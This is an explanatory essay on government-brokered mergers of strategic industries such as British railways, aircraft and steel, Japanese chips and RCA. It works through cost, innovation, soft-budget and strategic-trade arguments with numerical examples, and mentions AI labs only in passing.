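# State-brokered mergers of strategic industries, and what they imply for combining AI labs

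## What a state-brokered merger is and why governments arrange them

A state-brokered merger is a combination of rival firms that would probably not have happened, or not in that form, without government pressure or incentives. Over the past century, governments in Britain, Japan, France, South Korea, China and the United States have pushed makers of aircraft, cars, steel, computers, chips, trains and weapons to combine, usually in the hope of creating a stronger national producer. In 2026 there is the same hope for trains and steel in Europe, and some American writers want their government to take control of the companies that build artificial intelligence.

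### Permitting, brokering and nationalising

In an invented country, three shipyards called Arden, Brock and Calder build icebreakers. They compete for orders from the government, which is their largest customer, and from foreign buyers.

Suppose the companies Arden and Brock agree to merge because they expect to earn more together, and the antitrust authority approves the deal. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, prohibits rivals from fixing prices and allows an authority or a court to block a merger that would leave customers with too little choice. Here the state only permits a merger that the owners wanted and would have pursued without any minister's involvement.

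Suppose the two yards would rather stay apart, but the transport minister tells them that the order for the next four icebreakers will go to a yard twice the size of either. If they merge to win the order, the merger is state-brokered. Parliament could go further and pass an act combining all three yards into one company, even if the owners object. This would be a compelled merger, the strongest kind of state-brokered merger, in which law or ownership leaves the firms no choice.

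The state could also nationalise all three yards without merging them. It would buy them but leave each with its own managers, designs and order book, still bidding against the other two.

Real cases mix these elements. In 1967 the British government nationalised and merged the fourteen largest domestic steel companies to create the British Steel Corporation, according to a background note in the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009). Parliament had earlier compelled the railways to merge without nationalising them. Section 1 of the *Railways Act, 1921*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, listed the companies in each group and provided that they "shall be amalgamated", with a view to "more efficient and economical working". The companies kept some say over terms, because Section 2 gave them until 1 January 1923 to submit schemes they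 had agreed among themselves, which a tribunal would confirm if they met the Act's requirements.

The line between permitting and brokering is harder to draw, because a government can relax its own merger rules. In 2019 the European Commission vetoed a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which its backers had presented as an answer to China's CRRC. The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* (2026) reports that new EU merger guidelines, due for adoption in the week of 7 December 2026, would give officials more discretion to approve such deals. If Siemens and Alstom tried again and won approval, the merger would still count as permitted, since both firms wanted it in the first place. It would count as brokered if a government had talked them into it by promising approval. Applying the definition therefore always requires guessing what the firms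 would otherwise have done.

A national champion is a large domestic firm that a government favours so that it can compete abroad or secure supply at home. In its *Position Paper on National and European Champions in Merger Control* (2019), the Austrian competition authority (BWB) distinguishes such firms from companies that succeed by their own means. A champion need not come from a merger. Brazil, for example, founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a state company in 1969 and supported it with subsidies and preferential orders.

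Rationalisation means cutting the number of firms, plants or product lines in an industry to remove duplication. A merger does not necessarily lead to rationalisation, since a merged Arden–Brock might keep both docks and both design offices open for years. Rationalisation can also happen without a merger, for example if Calder closes.

In a research consortium, rival firms share some research but remain separate companies. For example, the three yards might jointly pay for a laboratory that tests hulls and still compete to sell ships. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

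### The reasons governments give

On 15 February 1960, Duncan Sandys, the British Minister of Aviation, gave one of the fullest explanations of why a government would arrange mergers. He told the House of Commons that aircraft had become more expensive and complex, that foreign competition had intensified, and that the government had sharply cut its military orders (Hansard, 1960). He had therefore suggested that the manufacturers form five major groups: two for fixed-wing airframes and guided weapons, one for helicopters and two for engines. The government would concentrate its orders on those groups, with exceptions for specialised needs and public policy, but would not buy shares in them.

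The argument from too few orders is that a merger spreads fixed costs over more ships. Suppose three icebreaker yards each spend $60 million a year on docks and designers, however many ships they build, and the country orders six ships a year. Fixed costs would be $30 million per ship if the yards split the orders evenly, but $10 million if one yard built all six. The saving comes from having fewer yards, though, and competition can also achieve that by driving out the weakest, as the OECD note points out. The case for a merger is stronger when competition can't do this well, for example because the government spreads its orders so that no yard fails, or because a closing yard would scatter a design team that the country wants to keep.

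Rising development costs are a different problem, since they come before the first sale. Sandys said firms had lacked the staff to finish designs quickly and the capital to carry the risk. But in the same statement he suggested a remedy that needed no merger, in which the government might pay part of the cost of launching a new civil aircraft and take a share of the sales proceeds. This arrangement was later known as launch aid. Rivals can also split the cost of a single project or share the early research in a consortium. Merging becomes necessary only if the state refuses to pay for several competing designs and the firms cannot agree on how to share one.

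Foreign competition is probably the most commonly cited motive today. The argument is that a firm has to be big at home to win abroad. The OECD note, drafted by David Spector and two co-authors, breaks this into four claims: that firms become more efficient as they grow, that markets alone do not produce large enough firms, that firms have too little incentive to merge on their own, and that governments can tell which champions to create. The note finds weak support for each, though it does not rule out that some such mergers are worthwhile. When an MP raised the risk of monopoly in 1960, Sandys replied that the House need not be alarmed, because aircraft makers faced keen international competition. That is a fair answer for airliners but a poor one for a weapon that a government will buy only from its own industry.

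Security of supply is a respectable economic reason for a government to pay for production at home. In a review of research on industrial policy, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) explain that a country becomes safer when it depends less on a foreign source of, for instance, semiconductors, but that individual firms don't take the whole of this benefit into account when they choose suppliers. This doesn't imply that one company should do all the production, and a navy worried about icebreakers would presumably feel safer with two yards than with one. Governments arrange mergers on security grounds mainly when they fear foreign ownership. France fended off an Italian bid by merging the state-owned gas company GDF with the private firm Suez. Spain's government backed a merger of Gas Natural and Endesa in 2006 for a similar reason, but the merger failed.

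Governments also arrange mergers to rescue failing firms. Heyer (2020), in *Failing Firm Analysis and the Current Economic Downturn*, expects recessions to raise both the number and the share of mergers in which at least one party is struggling to survive, but argues that this is no reason to judge them by looser standards. A merger appeals to ministers because the stronger firm takes on the weaker one's losses and the treasury may pay little or nothing. A subsidy, a sale of the useful parts or an ordinary bankruptcy would also deal with a failing firm, without making a second company share the problem.

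### The episodes, 1921 to 2026

- 1921: Parliament orders Britain's railway companies to combine, over the opposition of the companies' association, which The National Archives' *Eric Geddes* describes; the "Big Four" start work on 1 January 1923.
- 1957–1977: British ministers press aircraft makers into fewer groups, and in 1977 the state nationalises the main airframe firms.
- 1960s and 1970s: Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry urges makers of cars, steel and computers to merge or form groups.
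- 1966–1971: Britain's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, a public body, promotes mergers across manufacturing.
- 1967: The British government creates the British Steel Corporation.
- 1968: With research subsidies, the British government brings domestic computer makers together in ICL.
- 1970: France combines its state aircraft makers in Aérospatiale, which founds Airbus with a German partner.
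- 1976 and 1987: Japan, and later the United States, back research consortia of rival chip makers.
- 1993: American defence officials warn weapons makers that the budget will not support them all.
- 1999: South Korea's government presses Hyundai and LG to combine their memory-chip businesses, the origin of Hynix.
- 1999–2012: Japanese electronics groups pool chip and display businesses in Elpida, Renesas and Japan Display.
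- 2009: A Chinese government plan turns shipbuilding policy from encouraging new yards to consolidating existing ones.
- 2015: China merges its two state-owned train makers into CRRC.
- 2019: The European Commission vetoes the merger of Siemens and Alstom.
- 2026: The EU prepares looser merger guidelines, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for public ownership of American AI firms.

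### Why later failure proves little

Many of these mergers involved firms that were already in trouble, and this makes their results hard to read. Suppose Arden and Brock are both weak and merge at the minister's urging. Five years later the merged yard loses $30 million a year, while Calder, which stayed out, earns $40 million. The gap is $70 million, and a newspaper might well put it down to the merger. But suppose that Arden and Brock, left separate, would by then have been losing $50 million a year between them. In that case the merger improved matters by $20 million. The other two yards were simply $90 million worse off than Calder to begin with, and the two figures together make up the gap:

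−70 = (+20) + (−90)

The first number on the right is the effect of the merger. The second is selection bias, the difference that would have existed without the merger because of which firms the government chose. The accounts show only the −70. The OECD note makes this criticism of older merger studies, which compared merged firms with others in the same sector. If firms tend to merge when one of them has bad prospects, the other firms are not a valid comparison.

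The bias can also favour mergers. If a government chooses healthy firms, a merger that had no effect will look successful. *Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) notes that the bias is towards finding a benefit in private mergers, but that its direction is less clear in public ones because an outside party arranges them.

For the same reason, findings about ordinary mergers do not carry over neatly. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*, start from the fact that firms propose only mergers they expect to be profitable. Let M be the gain from market power, meaning the ability to charge more with one rival fewer, and C the gain from lower costs. The firms go ahead if

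M + C ≥ K

where K is a hurdle that the combined gain has to clear. With K at 1, a merger that brings no market power needs cost savings of at least 1. A merger with M at 2 clears the hurdle even if it raises costs by 1. So among the mergers that firms actually propose, those with the most market power tend to have the smallest savings, even where the two are unrelated across all possible mergers.

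If the government offers an inducement worth S to the firms, the condition becomes M + C + S ≥ K, and some mergers that the firms had considered and rejected now meet it. The earlier rejection would be a bad sign if the firms expected small savings, but not if they disagreed over which chairman would keep the job, or if the merger would improve national security in a way that brought shareholders no return.

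### What different kinds of evidence can show

In principle, the remedy is to compare merged firms with similar ones that escaped merger by something close to chance. Gaynor and colleagues came close to this with English hospitals, where 112 out of 223 merged between 1997 and 2006 under government direction. Most of the merging hospitals in London had deficits beforehand. But closing a hospital is unpopular, and politicians in closely fought seats campaigned against it, so of two similar hospitals, one could merge and the other not for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The researchers matched merged hospitals with similar ones that never merged, and followed them from two years before the merger to four years after. Activity and staffing fell, financial performance got worse, and waiting times rose. Labour productivity did not change, and clinical quality showed no sign of improvement.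 This is unusually direct evidence on government-arranged mergers, though hospitals do not develop new products or compete for export orders.

*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) uses another way to estimate how buyers would have done without the merger. It compares them with companies that bid for the same target and lost. Winners' and losers' shares had moved closely together for three years before the contest, but over the three years after it, American winners underperformed losers by 24 per cent. Standard measures, including the share-price reaction on announcement, did not detect the difference. These were private takeovers in contested auctions, and the study measures returns to the buyer's shareholders, which may not matter much to a minister.

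Few industries offer numbers like these. A country may have only two or three aircraft makers, so researchers can often do no better than compare pairs of firms, such as a merged chip maker and one that sold into the same market but did not merge. This accounts for a slump that hit both firms, but not for everything else that differed between them. Case histories help establish the order of events, particularly whether the losses came before the merger. Researchers can also use formal models to work out what should follow from a merger under stated assumptions, but the models don't show whether a given industry meets those assumptions.

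Government documents are useful because they record what officials expected a merger to achieve. Carlton (2009) argues in *Why We Need to Measure the Effect of Merger Policy* that data from before and after a merger are weak evidence alone, and that one also needs the specific predictions officials made at the time. In his statement, Sandys predicted better sales at home and overseas, among other things, and a historian can check these predictions. The statement is less reliable on how willing the firms were, because one would expect a minister to report "a ready acceptance" of reorganisation, as Sandys did. Later sections cover how governments applied pressure.

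Evaluations of research consortia provide some evidence on whether firms could have had some of the gains of a merger without merging. But firms usually choose to join a consortium, so these evaluations are also subject to selection bias.

Even a clean statistical result may not show whether a policy was worthwhile. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, notes a sceptic's objection to studies that isolate the accidental part of a policy: governments choose their targets, and poor information and lobbying distort those choices. A study of mergers that happened by chance would miss that harm. Juhász and colleagues also distinguish effectiveness, which means changing what the policy targeted, from success, which means fixing a real market failure without doing too much harm elsewhere. A government that wanted one icebreaker yard and got one has been effective, whether or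 not the country has better or cheaper icebreakers as a result. Most of the available studies measure something closer to effectiveness.

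## What economic theory predicts when rivals are combined

The main economic arguments for merging two aircraft makers are that the combined firm can spread its fixed costs and build more of one design. There are more arguments against it, which concern prices, research and how managers behave when they expect a rescue.

### Longer production runs

Suppose two firms each spend $60 million developing an airliner and each sell 100. Development then costs $0.6 million per aircraft. If one firm developed one design and sold 200, development would cost $0.3 million per aircraft, and the country would spend $60 million less on design and testing.

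Building more of one design also makes each aircraft cheaper to build. In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright reported that labour cost per aircraft fell steadily as output accumulated. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* states the rule in terms of the average over all the aircraft built so far, which drops by a fixed proportion whenever the total doubles. On the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", which RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* tested for reliability, each doubling cuts labour by a fifth:

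A(2n) = 0.8 × A(n)

A(n) is the average number of hours needed to build each of the first n aircraft. If the first 100 take an average of 10,000 hours each, the first 200 average 8,000. One firm building 200 aircraft therefore needs 1.6 million hours, while two firms building 100 each need a total of 2 million. To cut the average by another fifth, the single firm would have to build 200 more.

A merger without rationalisation saves none of this. If the merged company keeps both airliners and sells 100 of each, it still pays for two development programmes, and neither production line gets beyond its hundredth aircraft. To save the cost of a second programme, the company has to drop one design early, since cancelling an airliner that is already flying recovers none of the $60 million. Some customers for the cancelled design may go to a foreign maker, and if that left sales of 150, the development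 cost per aircraft would be $0.4 million.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe Wright's law as a relationship for a given model built in a given plant. A merged firm that splits production of one design between both partners' old factories, perhaps to avoid conflict between them, would therefore lose part of the benefit. Mensforth, in *Airframe Production* (republished 2019), found that Britain's wartime aircraft production took much more labour because it was dispersed and duplicated as a precaution against bombing. However, some very large American factories apparently outgrew their best size because they had to draw workers from too wide an area.

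It is also uncertain how much of the fall in cost comes from volume. Tools and materials improve with time, and cheap aircraft sell better, so cost and output could move together even if nobody learned anything on the production line. Lafond and colleagues observe that people have often read the curve as causal and used it to set policy. Wright was more careful. He avoided calling his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it, according to *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012). If costs would have fallen anyway, doubling the production run through a merger saves less than the curve suggests.

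### Williamson's trade-off

A merged firm has one rival fewer and may raise its price. In *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (Williamson, 1968), the American economist Oliver Williamson worked out how large the cost saving must be to make up for this. The economy loses when a higher price puts off buyers who would have paid more than the product cost to make. Economists call this the deadweight loss. On Williamson's approximation, the merger is worthwhile if

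ΔAC/AC > (k/2) × η × (ΔP/P)²

The left side is the proportional fall in average cost, and ΔP/P is the proportional rise in price. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, and k is the ratio of price to average cost before the merger. Because the formula squares the price rise, a small cost saving can offset a large price rise. If k and η are both 1, a cost reduction of 2 per cent is enough to offset a price rise of 20 per cent.

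Suppose the two firms together sell 200 aircraft at $10 million each, which is also what each aircraft costs to make. After the merger, the price rises to $12 million and sales fall to 160. The deadweight loss is about half of the $2 million price increase on each of the 40 lost sales, or $40 million. If the merger also cuts production costs by 5 per cent, it saves $80 million on the remaining 160 aircraft, for a net gain to the economy of $40 million.

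But buyers pay $320 million more for those 160 aircraft. Williamson left this out of his basic calculation because it is a transfer from customers to shareholders, but he accepted that giving it even a slight weight could sometimes reverse the conclusion. The home country gains the $320 million if the customers are foreign airlines, whereas its taxpayers pay it if the customer is the home air force.

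The formula also understates the savings a merger needs in industries that have only a few firms, where prices probably exceed costs already. Suppose that before the merger the aircraft sold for $10 million but cost $8 million. Each of the 40 lost sales then loses a further $2 million of value, which brings the total loss to $120 million. To break even, the merger has to save $0.75 million on each remaining aircraft, or about 9 per cent of its cost, rather than the 2.5 per cent the formula gives.

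Williamson himself noted that firms in a growing market might reach an efficient size without merging, in which case a merger only brings the savings forward, while the higher price persists. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and savings three times the yearly loss from the higher price, the merger yields a net benefit only if the firms would otherwise have needed more than four years to achieve those savings, or more than seven years if the savings are only twice the loss. He thought there was little point in waiting for internal growth in a static market, which helps the case for many state-brokered mergers, since ministers often act when orders are falling.

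In his example on technical progress, by contrast, a merger that immediately cuts costs by 10 per cent brings no net gain if it also slows annual productivity growth from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. He regarded effects of this kind as highly conjectural.

He was also wary of officials choosing which firms should merge. Checking whether a proposed merger does more good than harm is a much smaller job than finding the best pairing in an industry, and he wrote that antitrust agencies were not designed to "function in a brokerage capacity".

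### Parallel research

Parallel research means that several teams pursue different routes to the same goal at once. Suppose three firms are each trying to build a new kind of engine, and each has a 0.4 chance of success, independent of the others. All three fail with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

If the three merge and put everything into one route, that route needs a 0.784 chance of success to do as well as three separate attempts. The extra money may raise the chance that far if the team was short of engineers or test equipment, but probably not if the basic idea is wrong.

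Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, used this reasoning in 1961 to defend duplication in military research. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through his example. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two and finishing the better one lowers this to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it reduces the risk of finishing a bad design.

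Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, trying the designs one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Parallel research is therefore worth most when delay is expensive, and a government in no hurry could do well with one organisation trying one approach at a time.

The gain from several routes also depends on how different they are. If all three engines need the same new alloy and the alloy fails, all three fail. In a simple model, the three routes succeed or fail together with probability w and are independent otherwise. The correlation between any two routes is then w, and the chance of at least one success is 0.4w + 0.784(1 − w).

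| Correlation between routes | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain over a single route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 0.25 | 0.688 | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0 |

The middle column also shows the chance of success that a single, better-funded route would have to reach. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.592, which is much easier to reach than 0.784.

A merged organisation can keep several teams. The American atomic bomb programme began with five ways of producing fissionable material, carried four into production, and developed two bomb designs. Scherer notes, however, that routes within one organisation may be correlated because it favours certain broad approaches. But its teams can also learn from each other's results. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that every research decision should ideally draw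 on all available information, which requires results to flow more freely than competing firms would allow.

There is still a conflict with the cost argument, because the merged firm saves its $60 million by cancelling a design that may have been the one that worked. One answer is to develop several designs while they are cheap and choose between them later. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought this policy most clearly justified when the intended advance is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

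The case for funding rival designs in parallel depends on how early one can tell a good design from a bad one. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, noted that if the only way to find out is to spend the full $100 million on a system, no cheap early test is available, and a second system is just insurance bought at full price. But he also showed that first guesses were poor. Of 24 American weapon systems, only three ended up with the engine originally chosen for them, and in a group of six fighters, five needed extensive changes to the airframe. A minister who merges two design teams and picks the better design on paper is relying on the same sort of guess.

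In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of RAND described how the US military had drifted into relying on a single supplier chosen before anything was built. Before the Second World War, aircraft makers built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps flew them against each other. By around 1960 a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and was then tied to that supplier. Hitch thought this was seriously inefficient but admitted he had no practical alternative to the contracts that came with it.

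### Monopoly and the incentive to invent

Arrow's paper is better known for its argument that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive industry does. Suppose buyers take 100 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. An invention that lowers the unit cost to 50 would raise the monopolist's profit to 625, a gain of 225. Under competition, the price is 60 and buyers take 40 units, so an inventor could earn 400 from the same invention by charging producers a royalty of 10 per unit.

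The monopolist gains less partly because it sells fewer units and partly because the invention replaces a profit it already earns. If the invention cut the cost to 10, it would be worth 1,625 to the monopolist and 2,025 to the outside inventor, a difference equal to the monopolist's existing profit of 400. The gap is proportionally widest for small improvements, so on this model one would expect a protected national champion to neglect routine cost-cutting more than radical advances.

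By contrast, the economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued in the 1940s that large firms with some market power are better at innovation because they can pay for research out of profits, survive failures and keep rivals from copying the results. Arrow partly agreed, accepting that a monopolist may capture more of an invention's value and that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer. But a merged aircraft maker that stakes the company on one airliner gets little of this protection.

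Arrow also assumed that nobody else could enter the market or invent. That assumption doesn't fit a champion that sells airliners against foreign rivals, which may lose its existing profit if it doesn't innovate. Arrow's result is also less secure for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist selling both the old and the new product can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer whose product would have to compete with the old one. In the version of the model where the two products differ in quality, this happens only if the new one is better.

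The history of American fighter development offers evidence for both sides. In *The Cutting Edge*, which covers the field since 1945, Lorell and Levaux (1998) conclude that experience matters because firms build up expertise in particular kinds of system. They also find that the most dramatic breakthroughs came from secondary or marginal firms trying to compete with the leaders. These are the firms that a government is likely to merge into larger ones.

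### The soft budget constraint

A firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects the state to cover its losses, which weakens its reason to cut costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea by studying socialist economies. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) describes the constraint as softer the more likely the firm thinks a rescue is. The help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit.

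Suppose a merged firm could close a redundant plant and reduce its losses by $40 million, but closing it would cost $15 million in severance pay and strikes, which the state would not refund. If the managers think the state will cover the firm's losses with probability p, they expect closure to save the firm (1 − p) × $40 million. They will close the plant only if p is below 0.625. If p is 0.7, the expected saving is only $12 million, so they keep the plant open and the merger does not produce the saving that justified it.

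A merger can itself raise p. A government with three shipyards can let one fail and still buy ships at home, but it loses that option if they merge into one. It may promise never to bail out the remaining yard, but nobody has much reason to believe it. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this with other cases in economics where someone cannot commit to a policy in advance.

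State ownership adds a further difficulty. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials who supervise a failing state firm prefer to keep it going and hope for a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting their own failure. The problem should be milder in a privately owned champion if a rescue would wipe out its shareholders and the managers would lose their jobs.

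### Champions in export markets

The most sophisticated argument for a national champion comes from strategic trade theory, which studies how governments can shift profits from foreign firms to their own. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, Brander and Spencer (1985) showed that an export subsidy can make a country richer when a few firms share a world market and charge more than their costs. The subsidy makes it profitable for the home firm to sell more, and the foreign firm responds by selling less.

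Suppose one home firm and one foreign firm sell only to a third country, where the price is 100 minus the total number sold. Each unit costs 40 to make, and each firm chooses how many to produce. Without subsidies, each sells 20 and earns 400. If the home government pays its firm 15 per unit, the firm sells 30 and the foreign firm cuts back to 15. After deducting the subsidy, the home country earns 450, and the foreign firm's profit falls to 225.

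But the other government can do the same. If each chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both pay 12 per unit and each country ends up with 288, less than if neither had subsidized. *Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

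None of this is an argument for merging. If two home firms compete with one foreign firm in the same market, each sells 15 and earns 225, so the home country earns 450. If the two home firms merge and their costs stay the same, the market goes back to one firm on each side, and the merged firm earns 400. The merger lowers the home country's profit by 50 and raises the foreign firm's from 225 to 400, because the merged firm produces less than the two home firms did separately and its rival replaces part of the lost output. The merger would have to cut unit costs by about 4.6 per cent to be worthwhile for the home country.

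These results are fragile because slight differences in a model's structure can lead to strikingly different policies, as Brander (1995) stresses in *Strategic Trade Policy*. For example, if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy may be to tax exports. A government would need to know how firms in its industry compete before it could use the theory.

### Predictions to check against the record

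- Unit costs should fall after a merger when the firm closes plants or drops designs, and hardly at all when it keeps both partners' product lines.
- Prices should rise more for a captive domestic customer, such as an air force that buys only at home, than for airlines that can buy abroad.
- Mergers should do the most damage to innovation where the technology is uncertain and the partners were trying different approaches, and little where they were making near-copies of the same product.
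- A sole national supplier should receive more rescues, and close surplus plants more slowly, than a comparable firm with a domestic rival.
- If a merger brings no cost savings, foreign competitors should gain sales from it.

Which of these effects is larger in a given industry depends on quantities the models cannot supply, such as how correlated two design teams' ideas were or how likely managers thought a rescue was. The models also cannot measure the value of having a domestic supplier in wartime. They mostly treat the merged company as a single decision-maker from its first day, although two boards that a minister has pushed into a merger may spend years arguing over which factory to close.

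## How governments get unwilling firms to combine

Suppose the icebreaker yard Arden is worth $100 million on its own, and Brock offers its owners a share of a merged yard worth $80 million. They refuse. The $100 million is Arden's outside option, meaning what the firm would be worth if it refused the merger and stayed independent. A minister who wants the merger can change either figure. A grant of more than $20 million, payable only if the yards merge, makes the offer better than independence. So does anything that pushes the outside option below $80 million, such as losing the government's orders. Arden accepts if

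share of merged firm + inducement > outside option

A modest grant and a modest threat can together persuade owners to merge when neither would be enough alone. Suppose a firm's owners expect $100 million from staying independent and $80 million from merging. A $10 million government grant raises the value of merging to $90 million, and the threat of losing government orders cuts the expected value of independence by $15 million, to $85 million, so the owners agree to merge.

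Governments tend to find threats cheaper than grants, since a threat that works costs the treasury nothing. But a threat has less effect if owners doubt the government will carry it out. If losing the orders would cut Arden's value by $40 million, and the owners think the minister would withhold them with probability q, their outside option is worth $(100 − 40q) million. That is below $80 million only if q is more than 0.5.

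Brock has to agree as well. If Brock is also worth $100 million alone and the merged yard would be worth $220 million, both would gain from a more even split, and the minister only has to help them find one. If the merged yard would be worth only $170 million, no split leaves both better off, so the government has to put in more than $30 million or make independence less attractive.

### The levers, from persuasion to statute

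A lever is something a government can grant or withhold to make a firm accept a merger. The ranking of levers by force below is approximate, because a private request from a firm's only customer may influence the firm more than a small grant would.

| Lever | What it changes | Power the state needs | How a firm can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and brokerage | The split between the partners, or their beliefs about the future | None | Decline, or keep negotiating |
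| Grants and loans | Raises the value of merging | Money voted by the legislature | Raise the money elsewhere |
| Reserved orders | Raises the value of merging and lowers the outside option | Discretion over its own purchases | Sell to other customers |
| Credit and licences | Lowers the outside option | Influence over banks, or discretion over permits | Borrow abroad, use profits, or sue over a refused permit |
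| Antitrust clearance or refusal | Clearance opens the merger; refusal closes off another partner | A merger law that leaves room for judgement | Appeal, or stay independent |
| Share purchases | Who makes the decision | Money and a willing seller | Keep control in the hands of owners who won't sell |
| Statute | Removes independence as an option | A majority in the legislature, and usually compensation | Lobby against the bill or amend it |

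British ministers reserved aircraft orders for larger groups, and the country's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation lent money to merging firms. South Korea's government put pressure on LG through the company's creditors.

Antitrust clearance cannot make a reluctant owner sign. Antitrust review matters more when the authority blocks a deal the firm would have preferred. If Calder had offered $110 million for Arden, a veto of that deal would lower Arden's outside option from $110 million to $100 million, which is still too high for Brock's offer to succeed.

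A government can buy shares in a firm to replace an owner who objects. But if one family holds 60 per cent of the firm, buying the other 40 per cent achieves little. A statute overrides the family, although passing one gives every affected firm a chance to lobby. Some existing laws, such as the American Defense Production Act, give a government powers over firms without a new vote.

### Britain's Railways Act 1921

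During the First World War the British government controlled the railways and guaranteed the companies their 1913 net revenue. Both arrangements were due to end in August 1921. Hansard (1921) records Lord Lytton, who introduced the railways bill in the House of Lords, saying that the only alternatives were complete nationalisation and grouping. The companies had reason to take nationalisation seriously, and their shareholders could not count on returning to the independence of 1913. In the Commons debate of 26 May, also in Hansard (1921), the Labour MP J. R. Clynes recalled that the Prime Minister had expressed general sympathy with nationalisation in 1918, and that another minister had announced it as policy during that year's election campaign.

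The bill provided £60 million for the railway companies, half due at the end of 1921 and the other half at the end of 1922. Legally, the money settled the companies' claims arising from wartime control and was not a payment for merging. The Act distributed most of it according to their 1913 receipts and their arrears of maintenance. But Eric Geddes, the Minister of Transport, had tied the settlement to the principles of the bill and denied that the state had any obligation to restore the railways to their pre-war position. A company that fought the grouping therefore put its war claim at risk. Geddes said that those representing over 75 per cent of the capital invested in the railways had approved the settlement.

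The companies also gained a more secure income. A new tribunal would set charges meant to yield their 1913 net revenue, plus a return on later investment. If they earned more by cutting costs, 80 per cent of the excess would go to customers through lower charges and the companies would keep the rest. Lytton told the Lords that the companies would never have accepted £60 million without these provisions.

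If the companies in a group had not agreed on terms by 1 January 1923, the tribunal's three commissioners would write the scheme for them, and their decision would bind everyone as if Parliament had enacted it. The schemes were to take effect on 1 July 1923 unless the tribunal chose another date. Objectors could be heard and could appeal on points of law, but the tribunal could not let a company on Parliament's list stay out, so a company that refused to agree would get whatever terms the tribunal awarded.

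The valuation rule in Section 6 of the Railways Act 1921 reduced the reward for holding out. Suppose a small railway earns little, but merging with it would let a large neighbour close a parallel line and save £100,000 a year. In an ordinary negotiation, the small company could demand part of that saving. Under Section 6, the tribunal had to consider what each company earned separately and what it would contribute to the group, but had to ignore savings that arose solely from the Act's mergers. If shareholders consented, the Act also let a scheme compensate directors who lost their posts, which presumably made some of them less inclined to obstruct it.

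Most of the large companies settled in time. A notice of 2 January in The London Gazette (1923) lists a merger of the London and North Western with the Lancashire and Yorkshire under a scheme dated December 1921, a year before the deadline. The schemes for the southern and north-eastern groups were dated 22 and 30 December 1922. The tribunal itself settled the terms for the other two companies, the Caledonian and the North Staffordshire, on 29 June 1923 and brought them into the London, Midland and Scottish, according to the July notice in The London Gazette (1923). The two had not necessarily refused to merge, since The Railway Magazine reported that their terms were unfinished but that the group could operate substantially as one concern from 1 January.

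The companies won changes to the plan even though they were being forced to merge. Geddes dropped a proposal to pool receipts temporarily for the benefit of weaker lines after the companies objected. The government also gave up its plan to put workers' representatives on the boards when the directors opposed it and the unions did not insist. In May Geddes proposed six groups, two of them for the Scottish companies, which wanted English partners instead. By August the bill had four groups, two of which combined English and Scottish companies.

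### The founding of the Radio Corporation of America

The US Navy had no such statute in 1919, when it wanted to keep long-distance radio out of British hands. British Marconi was negotiating with General Electric for exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, which could send radio signals across oceans. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Commander Stanford Hooper warned his superiors about the sale. On 4 April Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, asked General Electric to consult the department before reaching a final agreement.

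A few days later, Hooper and Admiral William Bullard met the company's directors in New York. The directors said that no American company could buy the alternators, and that they owed it to their shareholders to recover the more than $1 million spent developing them. They gave up the sale after appeals to their patriotism. Bullard had also privately told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson was concerned.

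General Electric now had an expensive machine and no buyer, so it had a reason to create a customer. Young thought an American operating company would need a government charter granting it a monopoly, and naval officers helped draft the charter. But Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress first, and still favoured government ownership of radio. General Electric went ahead without the charter.

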